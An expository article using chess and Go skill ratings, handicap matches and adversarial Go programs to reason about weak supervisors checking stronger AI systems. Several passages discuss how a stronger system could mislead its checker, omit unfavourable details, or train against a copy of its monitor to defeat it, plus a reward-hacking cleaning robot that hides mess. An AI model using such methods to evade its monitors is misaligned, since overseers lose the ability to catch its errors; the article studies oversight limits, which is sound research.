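# What skill-rating gaps in games show about weak supervisors checking strong players

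## What a skill rating measures and what a supervisor does

An Elo rating measures a player's strength in a competitive game. The difference between two players' ratings predicts how they will score against each other. Players gain points when they do better than predicted and lose points when they do worse. Arpad Elo, a physics professor and chess master, developed the system in the 1950s. The United States Chess Federation adopted it in 1960, and the World Chess Federation, FIDE, in 1970. Sports bodies have since adopted it for football and other games, and AI researchers use it to rank language models.

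Skill ratings are relevant to AI safety because they measure the gap between a weaker party and a stronger one, and people and weaker programs increasingly have to check the work of AI systems that are better than they are at the task. In a game, a player rated 400 points below another might try to win, or might only try to notice the stronger player's mistakes or step in and change a move. A rating predicts the chance of winning, but it isn't designed to predict how well the weaker player can do the other two.

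### The rating curve

A player's expected score is the average result that the ratings predict, counting a win as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. For the weaker of two players the standard formula is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(gap/400))

where the gap is the stronger player's rating minus the weaker player's. At a gap of 400 the power of ten is simply 10, so the weaker player expects 1/11 of the points, about 9%. The table below works the formula for four gaps. Its last column gives the figures that FIDE (2023) prints in its rating regulations for official use.

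| Rating gap | Weaker player's expected score (formula) | Points, stronger to weaker | Weaker player's expected score (FIDE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 36% | 1.8 to 1 | 36% |
| 200 | 24% | 3.2 to 1 | 24% |
| 400 | 9% | 10 to 1 | 8% |
| 800 | 1% | 100 to 1 | 0% |

Each further 400 points multiplies the ratio in the third column by ten, so the weaker player's share shrinks quickly but never reaches zero. The official FIDE figures differ slightly at the largest gaps because they use Elo's original assumption of a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, while the formula assumes a logistic one, and because FIDE rounds to whole percentages. How well either version matches real games between very unequal players has to be checked against game results.

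An expected score also differs from the chance of winning, because a draw counts as half a point. Berg's *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess* fits a model of how often players draw, using a database of about 2.1 million games. For a player rated 2000 with white against one rated 2400, the model predicts a draw about 11% of the time. With an expected score of 9%, that means roughly 4 wins, 11 draws and 85 losses in 100 games. The difference between expected score and chance of winning matters when the formula is applied to supervision, because a supervisor either stops a harmful action or doesn't, with no equivalent of a draw.

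Levanzov (2026) explains in *The origin and accuracy of Elo rating* that, in Elo's model, each player's performance varies from game to game around a true strength, and the higher performance wins. Berg shows that Elo's formula follows if everyone's performances have the same spread and a particular skewed shape (the Gumbel distribution). Under these assumptions, a player rated 2500 performs between 2229 and 3049 about 95% of the time. The weaker player sometimes wins because the two players' ranges overlap, so a good performance by the weaker player can beat a bad one by the stronger. The formula therefore measures how often chance variation makes up for a difference in skill when both sides are doing the same thing and trying to win.

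### Where the numbers come from

Only differences between ratings have meaning. The FIDE regulations call the scale arbitrary, and adding 1,000 points to every player's rating would not change any prediction. The 400 in the formula is also a convention. Szczecinski (2026), in *New insights into Elo algorithm for practitioners and statisticians*, shows that stretching the whole scale does not change the predictions if the rating updates are stretched by the same factor.

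A rating is also meaningful only within a pool of players who have played one another, directly or through a chain of common opponents. Levanzov cites juniors in countries far from the main tournament circuit, such as Kazakhstan and Australia. They play mostly among themselves, so the group can improve without its ratings rising, because the same points keep circulating. For the same reason, a chess player's rating of 2000 can't be compared with a language model's rating of 2000 on a public ranking.

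A rating gap is an estimate, and it can be off by a good deal. In March 2024 FIDE gave every player rated below 2000 a one-off increase of 0.40 × (2000 − rating), because it had concluded that earlier rule changes had pushed ratings down. According to *FIDE adds rating points to more than 300 000 players*, about 350,000 people gained up to 400 points each, and their order stayed the same. But the gaps between them shrank. A player at 1000 moved to 1400 and a player at 1500 moved to 1700, so a gap of 500 became a gap of 300. The weaker player's expected score rose from 5% to 15%, although neither player's skill had changed.

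The usual way to keep the estimate current is to adjust it after each game:

new rating = old rating + K × (actual score − expected score)

K scales how far a rating moves after a game. FIDE uses 40 for newcomers, 20 for most players below 2400 and 10 for those who have reached 2400. With K at 20, the formula gives a player rated 2000 about 18 points for beating one rated 2400 and takes away a little under 2 for losing. One win therefore offsets ten losses, the ratio that a 400-point gap predicts, so a player who keeps scoring at that rate stays at about the same rating.

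The alternative is to use all the results at once and find the ratings that make them most probable. Statisticians call the underlying model Bradley–Terry, and *Modelling Competitive Sports* (2017) treats it as the proper statistical form of Elo's rule of thumb. Szczecinski shows that, for games with only wins and losses, the running update is a step-by-step version of the same fit. The match is exact when the expected score follows the logistic curve. The choice of method matters for ranking language models because running updates give different ratings depending on the order of the comparisons, as *SciArena* (2025), a platform that rates models on questions about scientific literature, points out. That sensitivity is tolerable for a human player whose strength drifts over the years, but it makes less sense for a model that stays the same from one comparison to the next.

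### Beating, detecting and overriding

To beat a stronger player, a weaker player has to find good moves for a whole game. Detecting a bad move requires less, because the supervisor only has to judge correctly that a given move by the stronger player is bad. It needs no plan and can spend all its effort on one position. Overriding, which means replacing the stronger player's move, is harder than detection because the supervisor must also find a better move.

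A person can have one of these abilities without another. A club player may see at once that a grandmaster has left a queen undefended, yet would still lose to that grandmaster almost every time. The same player may also mistake a good move for a blunder, such as when the grandmaster gives up a rook for an attack that pays off fifteen moves later. And a supervisor who correctly identifies a bad move can still replace it with a worse one. The Elo formula has no term for judging or correcting another player's moves. It uses the results of games between two players who both want to win to predict the results of more such games.

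Detection also involves two kinds of error. A supervisor can miss a bad move or raise a false alarm over a good one, and the two error rates can vary independently. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests language models as checkers of other models' answers, and reports separately how often a checker accepts correct answers and how often it rejects incorrect ones. A supervisor that rejects everything catches every fault, but it is useless because it also rejects everything good. The average of its two rates is 50%, the same as for tossing a coin.

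Even a fairly good supervisor can be wrong in most of its objections when faults are rare. In an invented example, a strong player makes 1,000 moves, 50 of them bad. The supervisor misses 20% of the bad moves and wrongly flags 10% of the good ones. It flags 40 bad moves and 95 good ones, so fewer than a third of its objections are right. Now the player improves until only 10 moves in 1,000 are bad, while the supervisor's error rates stay the same. The supervisor then flags 8 bad moves and 99 good ones, so only about 7% of its objections are right.

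Overriding has the same problem. If the supervisor replaces every move it flags, then in the first case it spoils 95 good moves to repair 40 bad ones, even if every repair succeeds. It helps overall only if a bad move does at least 2.4 times as much harm as a needless interference. In the second case, the figure is about 12. So a supervisor that guards against a rare disaster can raise many false alarms and still help, while one meant to improve a strong player's everyday decisions can raise very few. Some disagreements about whether weak supervision "works" are probably about which of these jobs the supervisor has.

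A weak supervisor can soften the trade-off by passing doubtful cases to a better and more expensive one. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) analyses this arrangement for language models. The weak checker gives each answer a score, and a policy uses the score to decide whether to accept the answer, reject it, or call the strong checker. Reducing either kind of error then requires more calls. The paper also warns that a calibrated checker, meaning one whose scores match the actual frequency of correct answers, can still be uninformative. If 95% of answers are correct and the checker gives every answer a score of 95%, its scores are perfectly calibrated but do not distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

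### Two opposing intuitions

Many people expect a weaker checker to do well because checking is easier than producing. For example, finding the prime factors of a large number can be extremely hard, but multiplying them to confirm the answer is trivial. *Hard2Verify* (2025) found a milder form of this asymmetry in difficult open-ended mathematics. Three language models wrote solutions and then checked their own work step by step, and human annotators decided what was correct. Each model judged a higher share of steps correctly than it had got right when writing the solutions. A model that approved every step would have scored the same on both, so the difference shows some ability to tell good steps from bad. Because each model checked its own work, the comparison includes no skill gap and can't show how much of the advantage remains when the author is stronger than the checker.

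The opposing intuition is that the stronger party can influence what the checker sees. It can pick a bad move whose refutation is slightly too hard for the checker to find, or write a report that leaves out unfavorable details. Factoring avoids this problem because the proposed answer contains everything the checker needs. Most work isn't like that, and *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (2025) states that verification is "not universally easier than generation".

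Something similar happens even when nobody intends to deceive. Zhou and colleagues had 15 language models both answer and check problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, all with known answers. When stronger models wrote the answers, checkers caught substantially fewer of the wrong ones and accepted only slightly more of the right ones. On harder problems, checkers recognised fewer of the correct answers, with no clear trend in how many wrong ones they caught. A model that was trying to deceive its checker could probably get even more wrong answers accepted.

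*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) argues that a checker's chance of accepting a wrong answer varies from one wrong answer to the next. A supervisor should therefore be measured on the kinds of wrong answers that the system it supervises tends to produce. It may do very well on errors that researchers planted for a test and poorly on that system's errors.

Chess falls somewhere between these intuitions. A supervisor can see the whole board, so the stronger player can't hide a piece. That makes supervision easier, but the supervisor still can't see the reason for a move.

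### Scalable oversight

AI researchers call this problem scalable oversight, though the meaning of the term has shifted. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) introduced it mainly as a problem of limited time. In the paper's example, the ideal training signal for an office-cleaning robot would be how happy the user would be after inspecting the result for a few hours. Nobody can spend hours on every training example, so the designers use quicker substitutes, such as whether any dirt is visible. A robot trained on visible dirt can then score well by hiding the mess under the rug. The task was to train a system well with a small amount of careful human judgement, and a human with enough time could still tell a clean office from a dirty one.

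*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) dropped that assumption. It defines scalable oversight as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task requires. More time doesn't necessarily help the supervisor, and the system may be trying to mislead them. This is the definition relevant to rating gaps. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) applies the Elo formula directly to this problem, with a weak model guarding against a stronger one.

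Researchers can tell whether a weak supervisor succeeded only if somebody knows the right answer. Bowman and colleagues handle this with a design called sandwiching, which places a model between the non-experts who supervise it and the experts, or answer key, used only to mark the outcome. In their first trial, people answered difficult exam questions, and reading questions under a tight time limit, with the help of an error-prone chat assistant. They beat the assistant alone by about 10 percentage points and their own unaided scores by up to 36. The trial was small, with results from four participants and 100 questions per task. It suggests that weak supervisors can improve on an unreliable assistant's answers, but it didn't test a hostile assistant. In games, the rules determine who won, and in chess an engine (a program that plays far better than any human) can also grade each move afterward.

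*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading developers now use AI systems to oversee other AI systems internally, including in safety evaluations. It says nobody has verified whether the overseeing systems are trustworthy, and counts this as a core research gap. It also cautions that the main proposals for letting weaker overseers control stronger systems might not extend to superhuman ones. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) adds that there is no documented case of a leading developer using such a scalable oversight protocol in production.

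## How well ratings predict results when the gap is large

Very unequal players seldom meet, so evidence about the rating curve is thinnest at the large gaps that matter most for supervision. *Why FIDE dropped the 400 point rule* (Friedel, 2025) reports a count by Jeff Sonas, a statistician who advises FIDE. Sonas found only 199 games between January 2022 and April 2023 in which a player rated 2600 to 2799 faced someone rated below 2000. The weaker players scored 7 of the 199 points, or 3.5%. Every gap was larger than 600 points, where the formula gives the weaker side about 3% at most. The weaker players therefore did slightly better than predicted, though seven points are too few to estimate by how much.

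### Weaker humans score above the formula

Berg had far more games, mostly with smaller rating gaps. In about 2.1 million games between players rated 2000 or more, Berg compared White's actual score with the formula's prediction. White moves first, which the formula ignores, and scored on average 4 percentage points above the prediction, the same effect as an extra 35 rating points.

Berg then fitted a straight line to see how the error changes with White's rating and with the gap. The formula overestimates the stronger player's score, and by more as the gap grows. At a gap of 417 points, the overestimate is as large as the first-move advantage, so a stronger player with White scores only what the formula predicts without an allowance for colour. The formula gives the weaker player 8% at that gap, while Berg's line gives about 8% with Black and 16% with White, or 12% on average, ignoring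 a smaller effect of White's own rating.

In Berg's worked example, a player rated 2400 has White against Magnus Carlsen, then rated 2872. The gap is 472 points, and the formula gives the weaker player an expected score of about 6%. The fitted model adds 9 percentage points, for a total of about 15%, which is what the formula would give a player rated 2573. About four of the nine points come from moving first, and most of the rest come from the size of the gap.

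Berg warns that the estimate may be less accurate for Carlsen because his rating is at the extreme end of the data. The model's corrections across the database run from 0 to 8 percentage points, so the 9-point correction in this example is outside that range. A straight line also can't be right at very large gaps, because it keeps adding to the weaker player's score when the true score must shrink towards zero. Extended to gaps of 600 to 800 points, it would give the weaker player about 9%, averaged over both colours, but Sonas's count found 3.5%.

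Ostasiewicz (2024), in *Evaluation of the Elo Rating System*, kept the shape of the Elo curve but re-estimated the 400 in its formula. The estimate used results from the 2022 Chess Olympiad in Chennai, a team event where players of very different strengths meet within a few days. The best fit was 512, which raises the weaker player's expected score from 9% to 14% at a 400-point gap and from 1% to 2.7% at an 800-point gap.

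The best-fitting number also depended on the players' level. For games between players rated around 2400, the usual 400 worked well. For players around 1800, the best fit was closer to 800, so a player 400 points behind could expect to score 24%. The best-fitting number also rose sharply when Ostasiewicz looked only at pairs more than 600 points apart.

Ostasiewicz suspects that strong players underestimate weak ones and don't try as hard. The same pattern appeared when both players were rated below 2000, though there were few such games. Rating errors could also produce it. Both the Olympiad and Sonas's count came before FIDE's 2024 correction, which raised ratings below 2000, so some of the weaker players were probably underrated. Random error has a similar effect, because pairs with a very large rating gap will often include someone whose rating is temporarily too high or too low.

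These explanations have different consequences for supervision. If strong players lose points through carelessness, that does not help a weak supervisor check a system that is never careless. If the ratings are wrong, the weaker players did not really do better than the formula predicts for their true skill.

### Weaker engines score below it

Berg ran the same analysis on nearly 100,000 games between chess engines rated above 2900 and found that the effect of the gap was reversed. The first-move advantage was similar, at 39 rating points, but the stronger engine scored more than the formula predicts, and the difference grew with the gap. In Berg's example, an engine rated 3400 has White against one rated 3200. The weaker engine's expected score is 24% under the formula. The fitted model adds 119 points to the stronger engine's rating, which lowers the weaker engine's expected score to about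 14%. Roughly half of that drop comes from the stronger engine moving first.

Berg doesn't explain the reversal. An engine doesn't take a weak opponent lightly, and a fixed version can play many games, which makes its rating more accurate. These two differences could explain why the human pattern disappears, but not why the opposite pattern appears.

Engine games are probably a closer comparison than human games for one program supervising another. In engine games, the formula overstates the weaker side's chances, so using the human results to correct a forecast about AI supervision would move it in the wrong direction.

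### FIDE's 400-point rule

FIDE uses only part of its own curve when it updates most ratings. Under its regulations, a gap of more than 400 points counts as 400 for a player rated below 2650. The same cap applied to players rated 2650 or higher until 1 October 2025, when FIDE began to use their full gaps. The change affects about 70 grandmasters.

With the cap, a top player's expected score was never above 92%, so they gained at least 0.8 points for each win against a much weaker opponent. Friedel mentions that Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's top players, gained nine points from 11 wins against opponents rated as low as 1800. With the full gap, FIDE's table rounds the expected score to 100% against someone more than 735 points weaker, so the top player gains nothing for a win and loses 5 points for a draw.

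Sonas calculates that a grandmaster who scores 12.5 in 13 such games, about the average in the 199 games, gains 5 rating points under the cap and loses 5 without it. Actual results lie between the two rules' predictions, and Sonas suggests that a cap of 500 or 600 points would probably match them better. For rapid and blitz chess, FIDE (2024) instead leaves games unrated if the gap is 600 points or more and either player is rated above 2600.

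The cap is a rule for awarding rating points and isn't evidence that weaker players score 8% however large the gap becomes, but it does affect what the ratings mean. When two players are 900 points apart, their ratings depend almost entirely on games against opponents rated between them, and the few games between players so far apart do little to correct those ratings.

### Draws

Because a draw counts as half a point, an expected score of 9% could mean 9 wins and no draws in 100 games, or 18 draws and no wins. The actual mix depends on how often the players draw, and stronger players draw more.

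Among equally rated humans in Berg's database, the share of draws rises with rating from 35% to 55%. Among equally rated engines, it ranges from 46% to 84%. When two equally rated engines draw 84% of their games, each has an expected score of 50% but wins only 8% of the time.

Stronger players also draw more often when the gap is large. In the earlier example of a player rated 2000 with White against one rated 2400, Berg's model of draws implies that the weaker player wins about 3.6% of games. If both players are rated 400 points higher, the expected score stays the same, but draws rise from 11% to 14% and the weaker player's wins fall to 2.1%. From the Olympiad results, Ostasiewicz estimates that a player rated 2500 draws more than 10% of games against opponents 500 points weaker, while a player rated 1500 with the same advantage draws less often.

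The expected score therefore tends to overstate a supervisor's chance of an outright win by more as both sides improve.

### Why human and engine ratings can't be subtracted

The strongest engine in Berg's data had a rating of 3496, and Carlsen's was 2872. These ratings come from separate pools, because the engines on that list earned theirs by playing one another, so the gap between them isn't good evidence that Carlsen would score about 3% against the engine. The two pools are much more separate than the isolated groups of juniors that Levanzov describes.

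The engines also played faster games, with 15 minutes for 40 moves, while FIDE requires at least two hours per player for a 60-move game if either player is rated 2400 or higher. A match could align the two rating scales at one point but not everywhere, because the formula errs in opposite directions for humans and engines.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, tried to build such a link for the board game Go, and had to make many assumptions to do it. They started from ELF OpenGo, a program that had won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals. Statistically, 20 wins out of 20 show only that the program would win at least 83% of such games, which corresponds to a gap of about 280 points. The researchers assumed that it would beat the best human at least 90% of the time, and rated it 400 points above that player.

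They then added up the rating gaps between ELF OpenGo and several versions of KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. Some of these gaps were measured in games and others were extrapolated. They concluded that KataGo, with a moderate amount of search, was more than 600 points above the top human. They acknowledge that this sum is valid only if the ratings of strong programs are transitive, and in their main experiment they found a striking case in which the ratings are not.

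### When a weak player has a winning method

A set of players is transitive if, whenever A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A also usually beats C. Rock-paper-scissors breaks this rule, so giving each move a single number can't show which beats which. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) cites violations of transitivity among Go programs and in human chess results.

One influential theory holds that this matters less among strong players. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) compare a game to an upright top. Height represents skill, and width represents how many strategies at that level beat one another in circles. The top is widest in the middle, where many styles counter each other, and narrows towards the best and worst strategies.

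Czarnecki and colleagues prove that players of middling skill can form extremely long cycles. Go has a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies in which each beats the one before it and the first beats the last. The proof uses artificial players who signal an identity number through their early moves and then win or lose on purpose according to a table, which no one trying to win would do. The evidence that cycles become shorter among the strongest players comes mainly from experiments, in which the researchers generated about 1,000 programs per game for small games such as tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and Go on a 3×3 board. If the pattern holds in full-sized games, ratings should become more reliable as players get stronger.

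The Go experiment by Wang and colleagues is hard to reconcile with that expectation. They trained a program, called the adversary, solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. It played about a million games, mostly against successively stronger versions of KataGo, and learned only from its own moves. It could also query KataGo's neural network to predict KataGo's replies. Training the adversary took 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

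The adversary loses to human amateurs, but it won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at a superhuman setting of 4,096 visits (positions searched) per move. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used 10 million visits, which take more than an hour per move on good home hardware.

It lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the method from the game records and used it without a computer's help to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server.

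No single rating fits the adversary's results. It would be rated about 620 points above KataGo, a superhuman program, based on their games against each other, but below amateurs based on its games against them. A supervisor who judged the adversary by its games against humans would have predicted almost no wins against KataGo.

KataGo's developer responded by adding positions from the attack to the program's training. That worked against the original adversary, which then lost all 50 games against one of the retrained versions. After further training of its own, the adversary won 47% of games against the same version at 4,096 visits. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence on later versions and added two others. One was to alternate nine rounds of attack and defence. The other was to replace KataGo's type of neural network with a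 vision transformer, a different design that might not share the weakness. New adversaries beat all three:

| Defence | Defender's visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training on attack positions (December 2023 version) | 512 | 91% |
| Training on attack positions (December 2023 version) | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on attack positions (May 2024 version) | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
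| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The rows come from six adversaries, five of which used some form of the ring attack. The 91% came from the sixth, which used an unrelated trick in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then can't recapture because of a rule against repeating positions. More search usually helped the defender. The adversary that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096.

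The defences did increase the computing power needed for an attack. Tseng and colleagues also found that training against a known, unchanging attack works well and takes little computing power. In the alternating scheme, each defender quickly learned to beat the previous attacker more than 95% of the time. But the last defender still lost to new attackers trained with 5% to 26% of the computing power used to train the defender. Human players find the variants of the ring attack about equally easy to stop, while the programs had to learn to stop each one almost from scratch.

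These results are compatible with the spinning-top theory if KataGo is further from perfect play than its superiority over humans suggests. The theory predicts few cycles among the very best strategies, and a program can beat every human without playing one of them. The programs that Czarnecki and colleagues sampled were also general players, not trained to exploit one particular opponent. Czarnecki and colleagues recognise that training can produce weak strategies that beat a chosen target.

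The Go results mean that a large rating gap doesn't guarantee that the stronger side will succeed. A weak supervisor might know a method that works against one system. But to find such a method, the Go researchers needed a fixed opponent, unlimited practice games and a way to query that opponent's network. A supervised system could have the same opportunity if it can practise against a copy of its monitor, and then even a higher-rated monitor might fail.

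### When gaps don't add up

A game can be fully transitive and still not fit Elo ratings, because the formula also assumes additivity, meaning the gap between A and C equals the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C. When the gaps add, the ratios of points scored multiply. If A outscores B three to one, and B outscores C three to one, Elo predicts that A will outscore C nine to one.

Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022), in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*, show that when this assumption fails, Elo can even rank players in the wrong order. In their example, the first of three players narrowly beats both of the others, and the second beats the third almost every time. Suppose the first player wins 51% of games against each opponent, and the second wins 99% against the third. The first player is the best, because they beat both of the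 others more often than not. But Elo rates the second player highest, because that player collects more points overall by beating the third so often. The fitted ratings give the first player only about a 33% chance against the second, when the true figure is 51%.

Additivity matters most at large gaps, because these are usually sums of smaller measured gaps, and small errors in each step compound. On the standard Elo curve, which uses a scale value of 400, an 800-point gap means a 100-to-1 ratio of expected scores. With the value of 512 that Ostasiewicz fitted to the Olympiad, the same gap means about 36 to 1. The choice of opponents can also distort the steps. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* shows that adding near-copies of one player to a pool can quickly increase Elo's prediction errors.

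Bertrand and colleagues propose a second number for each player, which they call consistency. Their model multiplies the gap in strength between two players by both players' consistency before the usual curve converts it into a win probability. A more consistent player beats weaker opponents and loses to stronger ones more reliably, so there are fewer upsets. Two supervisors with equal strength but different consistency could therefore have quite different chances against the same stronger system.

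The researchers hid 20% of the results in a collection of games between programs and predicted them from the rest. Their method was more accurate than Elo on average, with the largest gains in games known for cycles, such as a simplified form of poker. They also analysed 4.7 million online chess games and 1.7 million games of StarCraft II, a strategy video game. Under their model, chess was fully transitive among pairs of players who had met more than 80 times, while StarCraft was less transitive. The chess data included only games in which a player rated 2400 or more faced one rated at least 2200, so the data can't be used to test whether additivity holds across a gap of 1,000 points.

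## How large a handicap offsets a skill gap

A rating gap predicts results when both players start on equal terms, but supervisors and the systems they check seldom do. Supervisors may be able to read records that the system can't change, veto its actions, or spend an hour on a decision that took the system a second. Weaker players in board games have long received similar advantages, called handicaps or odds. In chess the stronger player starts without one or more pieces, and in Go the weaker player starts with extra stones on the board. In the mid-19th century, before ratings existed, players described someone's strength by the odds that person needed against a master (Labelle, 2016, *Elo Win Probability Calculator*).

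The break-even rating of a handicap is the rating at which a player scores 50% with it against a given opponent. If a player rated 1800 breaks even against one rated 2400 who starts without a knight, the missing knight offsets a 600-point gap between them. Break-even ratings are especially useful when the opponent is an engine, because calculating them takes only the human players' ratings and results, not a rating for the engine.

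### Leela's results at odds

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source chess engine. Its volunteers run versions of it on the website Lichess that start with pieces missing, and by December 2025 these had played more than a million games, most of them casual. In a much stricter event, 19 strong players met at a club in Jerusalem on 29 November 2025 to play the engine for prize money, under conditions that ruled out cheating. Each player had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds per move. The engine moved at blitz speed and played up to 12 games at once on a home computer.

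Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* reports 31 games in which the engine started without a rook. It won 18, drew 8 and lost 5, so the humans scored 29% of the points and won 16% of the games. The humans' average rating was 2166, and the engine's performance rating was 2321, which is the rating at which the Elo formula predicts the engine's score against opponents of that average strength.

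Those figures alone would put the break-even rating for a rook at 2321 in slow games. The project estimates about 2400 instead. Twelve of the 17 people who played at rook odds were aged 12 to 23, and young players' ratings often lag behind their strength. The engine also performed better against stronger opposition, reaching 2417 in 17 games against titled players. It is set up to face an opponent good enough to score 50%, so if the opening goes badly it often allows an early draw by repetition, which weaker players accept but stronger ones decline. For a knight, the project puts the break-even rating near 2600, but only two games in Jerusalem tested that handicap, and the engine won both.

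Every player who beat the engine scored at least 97% for accuracy on Lichess, which compares a player's moves with an engine's choices. Some players lost with 90% to 92%. In a typical loss, the engine gradually reduced its disadvantage until one serious human error made the game close, and smaller errors then decided it.

Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a test with a larger handicap and much less time. The engine started without its queen, and the human started without a knight. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who helps run the project, offered $300 to the first titled player with a Lichess blitz rating over 2500 to outscore the engine over 30 consecutive games. The engine scored over 86% in the first 300 games, played at three minutes per player with no added time, or a similar limit.

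Kaufman then allowed an extra second per move. Grandmasters and international masters (the title just below) played more than 400 games at that limit. Only Jeffery Xiong, whose FIDE blitz rating is above 2700, beat the engine overall, 20 to 14. The runner-up lost 32 to 25, two others scored around 30%, and nobody else came close to 30%. The engine performed at a FIDE blitz rating of about 2580.

Hikaru Nakamura played three matches against odds versions of Leela in 2025. He drew the match at queen odds, which was bullet chess, with only a minute or two per player. He won one game, drew two and lost 13 at knight odds, with three minutes plus two seconds per move. *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* (Kaufman, 2025) reports that this 12.5% score was well above the 4% that other players in the world's top 50 had scored in 80 games. He lost the match at rook odds, played at the same speed,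 by 9.5 to 4.5. *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman, 2025) reports that Nakamura had expected the larger handicap to make more of a difference.

Joel Benjamin, a three-time US champion then rated 2473, had played enough games at ten minutes plus three seconds per move to allow a direct comparison of several handicaps. The scores below come from *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Kaufman, 2024). The last column gives the rating difference at which the Elo formula predicts each score.

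| Leela's handicap | Benjamin's score | Equivalent rating difference |
|---|---|---|
| No knight | 10% | 374 points behind |
| No rook | 28% | 164 points behind |
| No rook, and Benjamin moves first | 43% | 49 points behind |
| No queen | 94% | 478 points ahead |

Removing a rook from the engine's side instead of a knight was worth about 210 rating points to Benjamin. Nakamura's two blitz scores give almost the same figure, although his is inflated because he moved first in eight of the 14 rook games. The project's break-even estimates for the two handicaps differ by 200 points. The samples are too small to put much weight on how closely these figures agree, but they suggest that a rook's extra value over a knight is fairly stable among strong players.

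### The same piece is worth more to better players

A given handicap offsets a larger rating gap between strong players than between beginners. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal quotes an older estimate by Kaufman, who was then rated about 2400. Kaufman had played many games at knight odds against students and broke even with those rated about 1800. An 1800 player could probably give a knight to a 1400 player, a 1400 player to an 1100, and an 1100 player to a 900. A knight therefore offsets a gap of about 600 points in the first case and 200 in the last. Kaufman guessed that it might be worth 50 points among average eight-year-olds.

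Weak players often lose pieces by accident, so they may soon lose the advantage of an extra knight. A strong player keeps that advantage, exchanges other pieces and wins the simplified position.

Labelle fitted a curve to estimates of this kind and to the results of handicap matches:

rating points per pawn = 26.59 × e^(average rating/1020)

A pawn is worth about 71 rating points when the two players' ratings average 1000, 189 when they average 2000 and 414 when they average 2800, so its value doubles roughly every 700 points. Kaufman's estimates were part of the data used to fit the curve, so the curve doesn't independently confirm them.

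### Thinking time

In the slow games, Leela played at blitz or bullet speed no matter how much time its opponent had. The extra time therefore helped only the human, giving Leela a second handicap on top of the missing piece.

The Leela Chess Zero project compares the Jerusalem games with 59 blitz games at rook odds against grandmasters from the world's top 50. The engine's performance rating was 2909 in the blitz games and 2321 in Jerusalem, about 600 points lower. The project estimates that the quality of human play usually differs by about 500 points between these speeds, so time may matter even more in odds games. But the two ratings come from games against different players, and if the Jerusalem players were underrated, the true difference is smaller.

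Benjamin played at knight odds under two time controls, so comparing his results avoids the problem of different players. With ten minutes plus three seconds per move, he scored 10%, winning only one of 77 games. In January 2025 he played an eight-game match with an hour plus 30 seconds per move, under conditions set out in *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (Leela Chess Zero, 2025). He won two games, drew five and lost one, according to Kaufman, quoted in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Blass, 2025). His score was therefore 56%, an improvement equivalent to more than 400 rating points.

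Eight games are too few to estimate that number precisely. Both of Benjamin's wins also came on the first day, before the team raised the engine's search limit from 20,000 to 30,000 positions per move. The engine won one of the remaining five games and drew four. Kaufman thought the change in results could have been a coincidence.

Humans who start a knight ahead have almost no chance of winning at the fastest speeds. Kaufman told Restrepo (2025), in the same forum thread, that the knight-odds version had lost none of nearly 1,000 bullet games with its current network, and only two of nearly 1,500 blitz games since the increase in search.

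Benjamin accepted an hour instead of the planned 90 minutes, and his reason helps to explain why time matters so much. Many moves win with an extra knight, so according to Kaufman's account, Benjamin saw his task mainly as making sure he had overlooked nothing, and he didn't expect the last half hour to help. This is close to a supervisor's task, and it suggests that extra time helps less once the supervisor can check each move properly.

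### Engines that play for mistakes

The value of a handicap also depends on how the stronger side uses its skill. In 2023 titotal, an amateur with an estimated FIDE rating of 1100, tried several handicaps against Stockfish 14, one of the strongest conventional engines. Without a handicap, titotal would almost never win.

With Stockfish missing its queen, titotal won nine games out of ten. With two bishops missing, titotal won two out of four. With a rook missing, titotal needed about 20 games to get a draw and another 30 to get a win. With a knight missing, titotal played a few games and had no success.

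Titotal tried to avoid obvious blunders and to exchange pieces at every opportunity. Exchanges left fewer traps to fall into and increased the relative size of titotal's lead. On the usual scale, where a queen is worth nine pawns, a rook five and a bishop or knight three, titotal began the queen-odds games with 39 points against 30. Once all the bishops and knights were off the board, the totals were 27 and 18, so the nine-point lead had grown from 30% to 50% of the opponent's total.

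Two bishops are worth only one point more than a rook on this scale, but they helped far more. Titotal's explanation is that a rook is stuck in the corner during the opening and becomes useful late in the game. Until then, the human is in effect playing Stockfish on equal terms, and usually loses most of the advantage. The two-bishop result comes from only four games, but about 50 games at rook odds leave little doubt that the rook alone wasn't enough.

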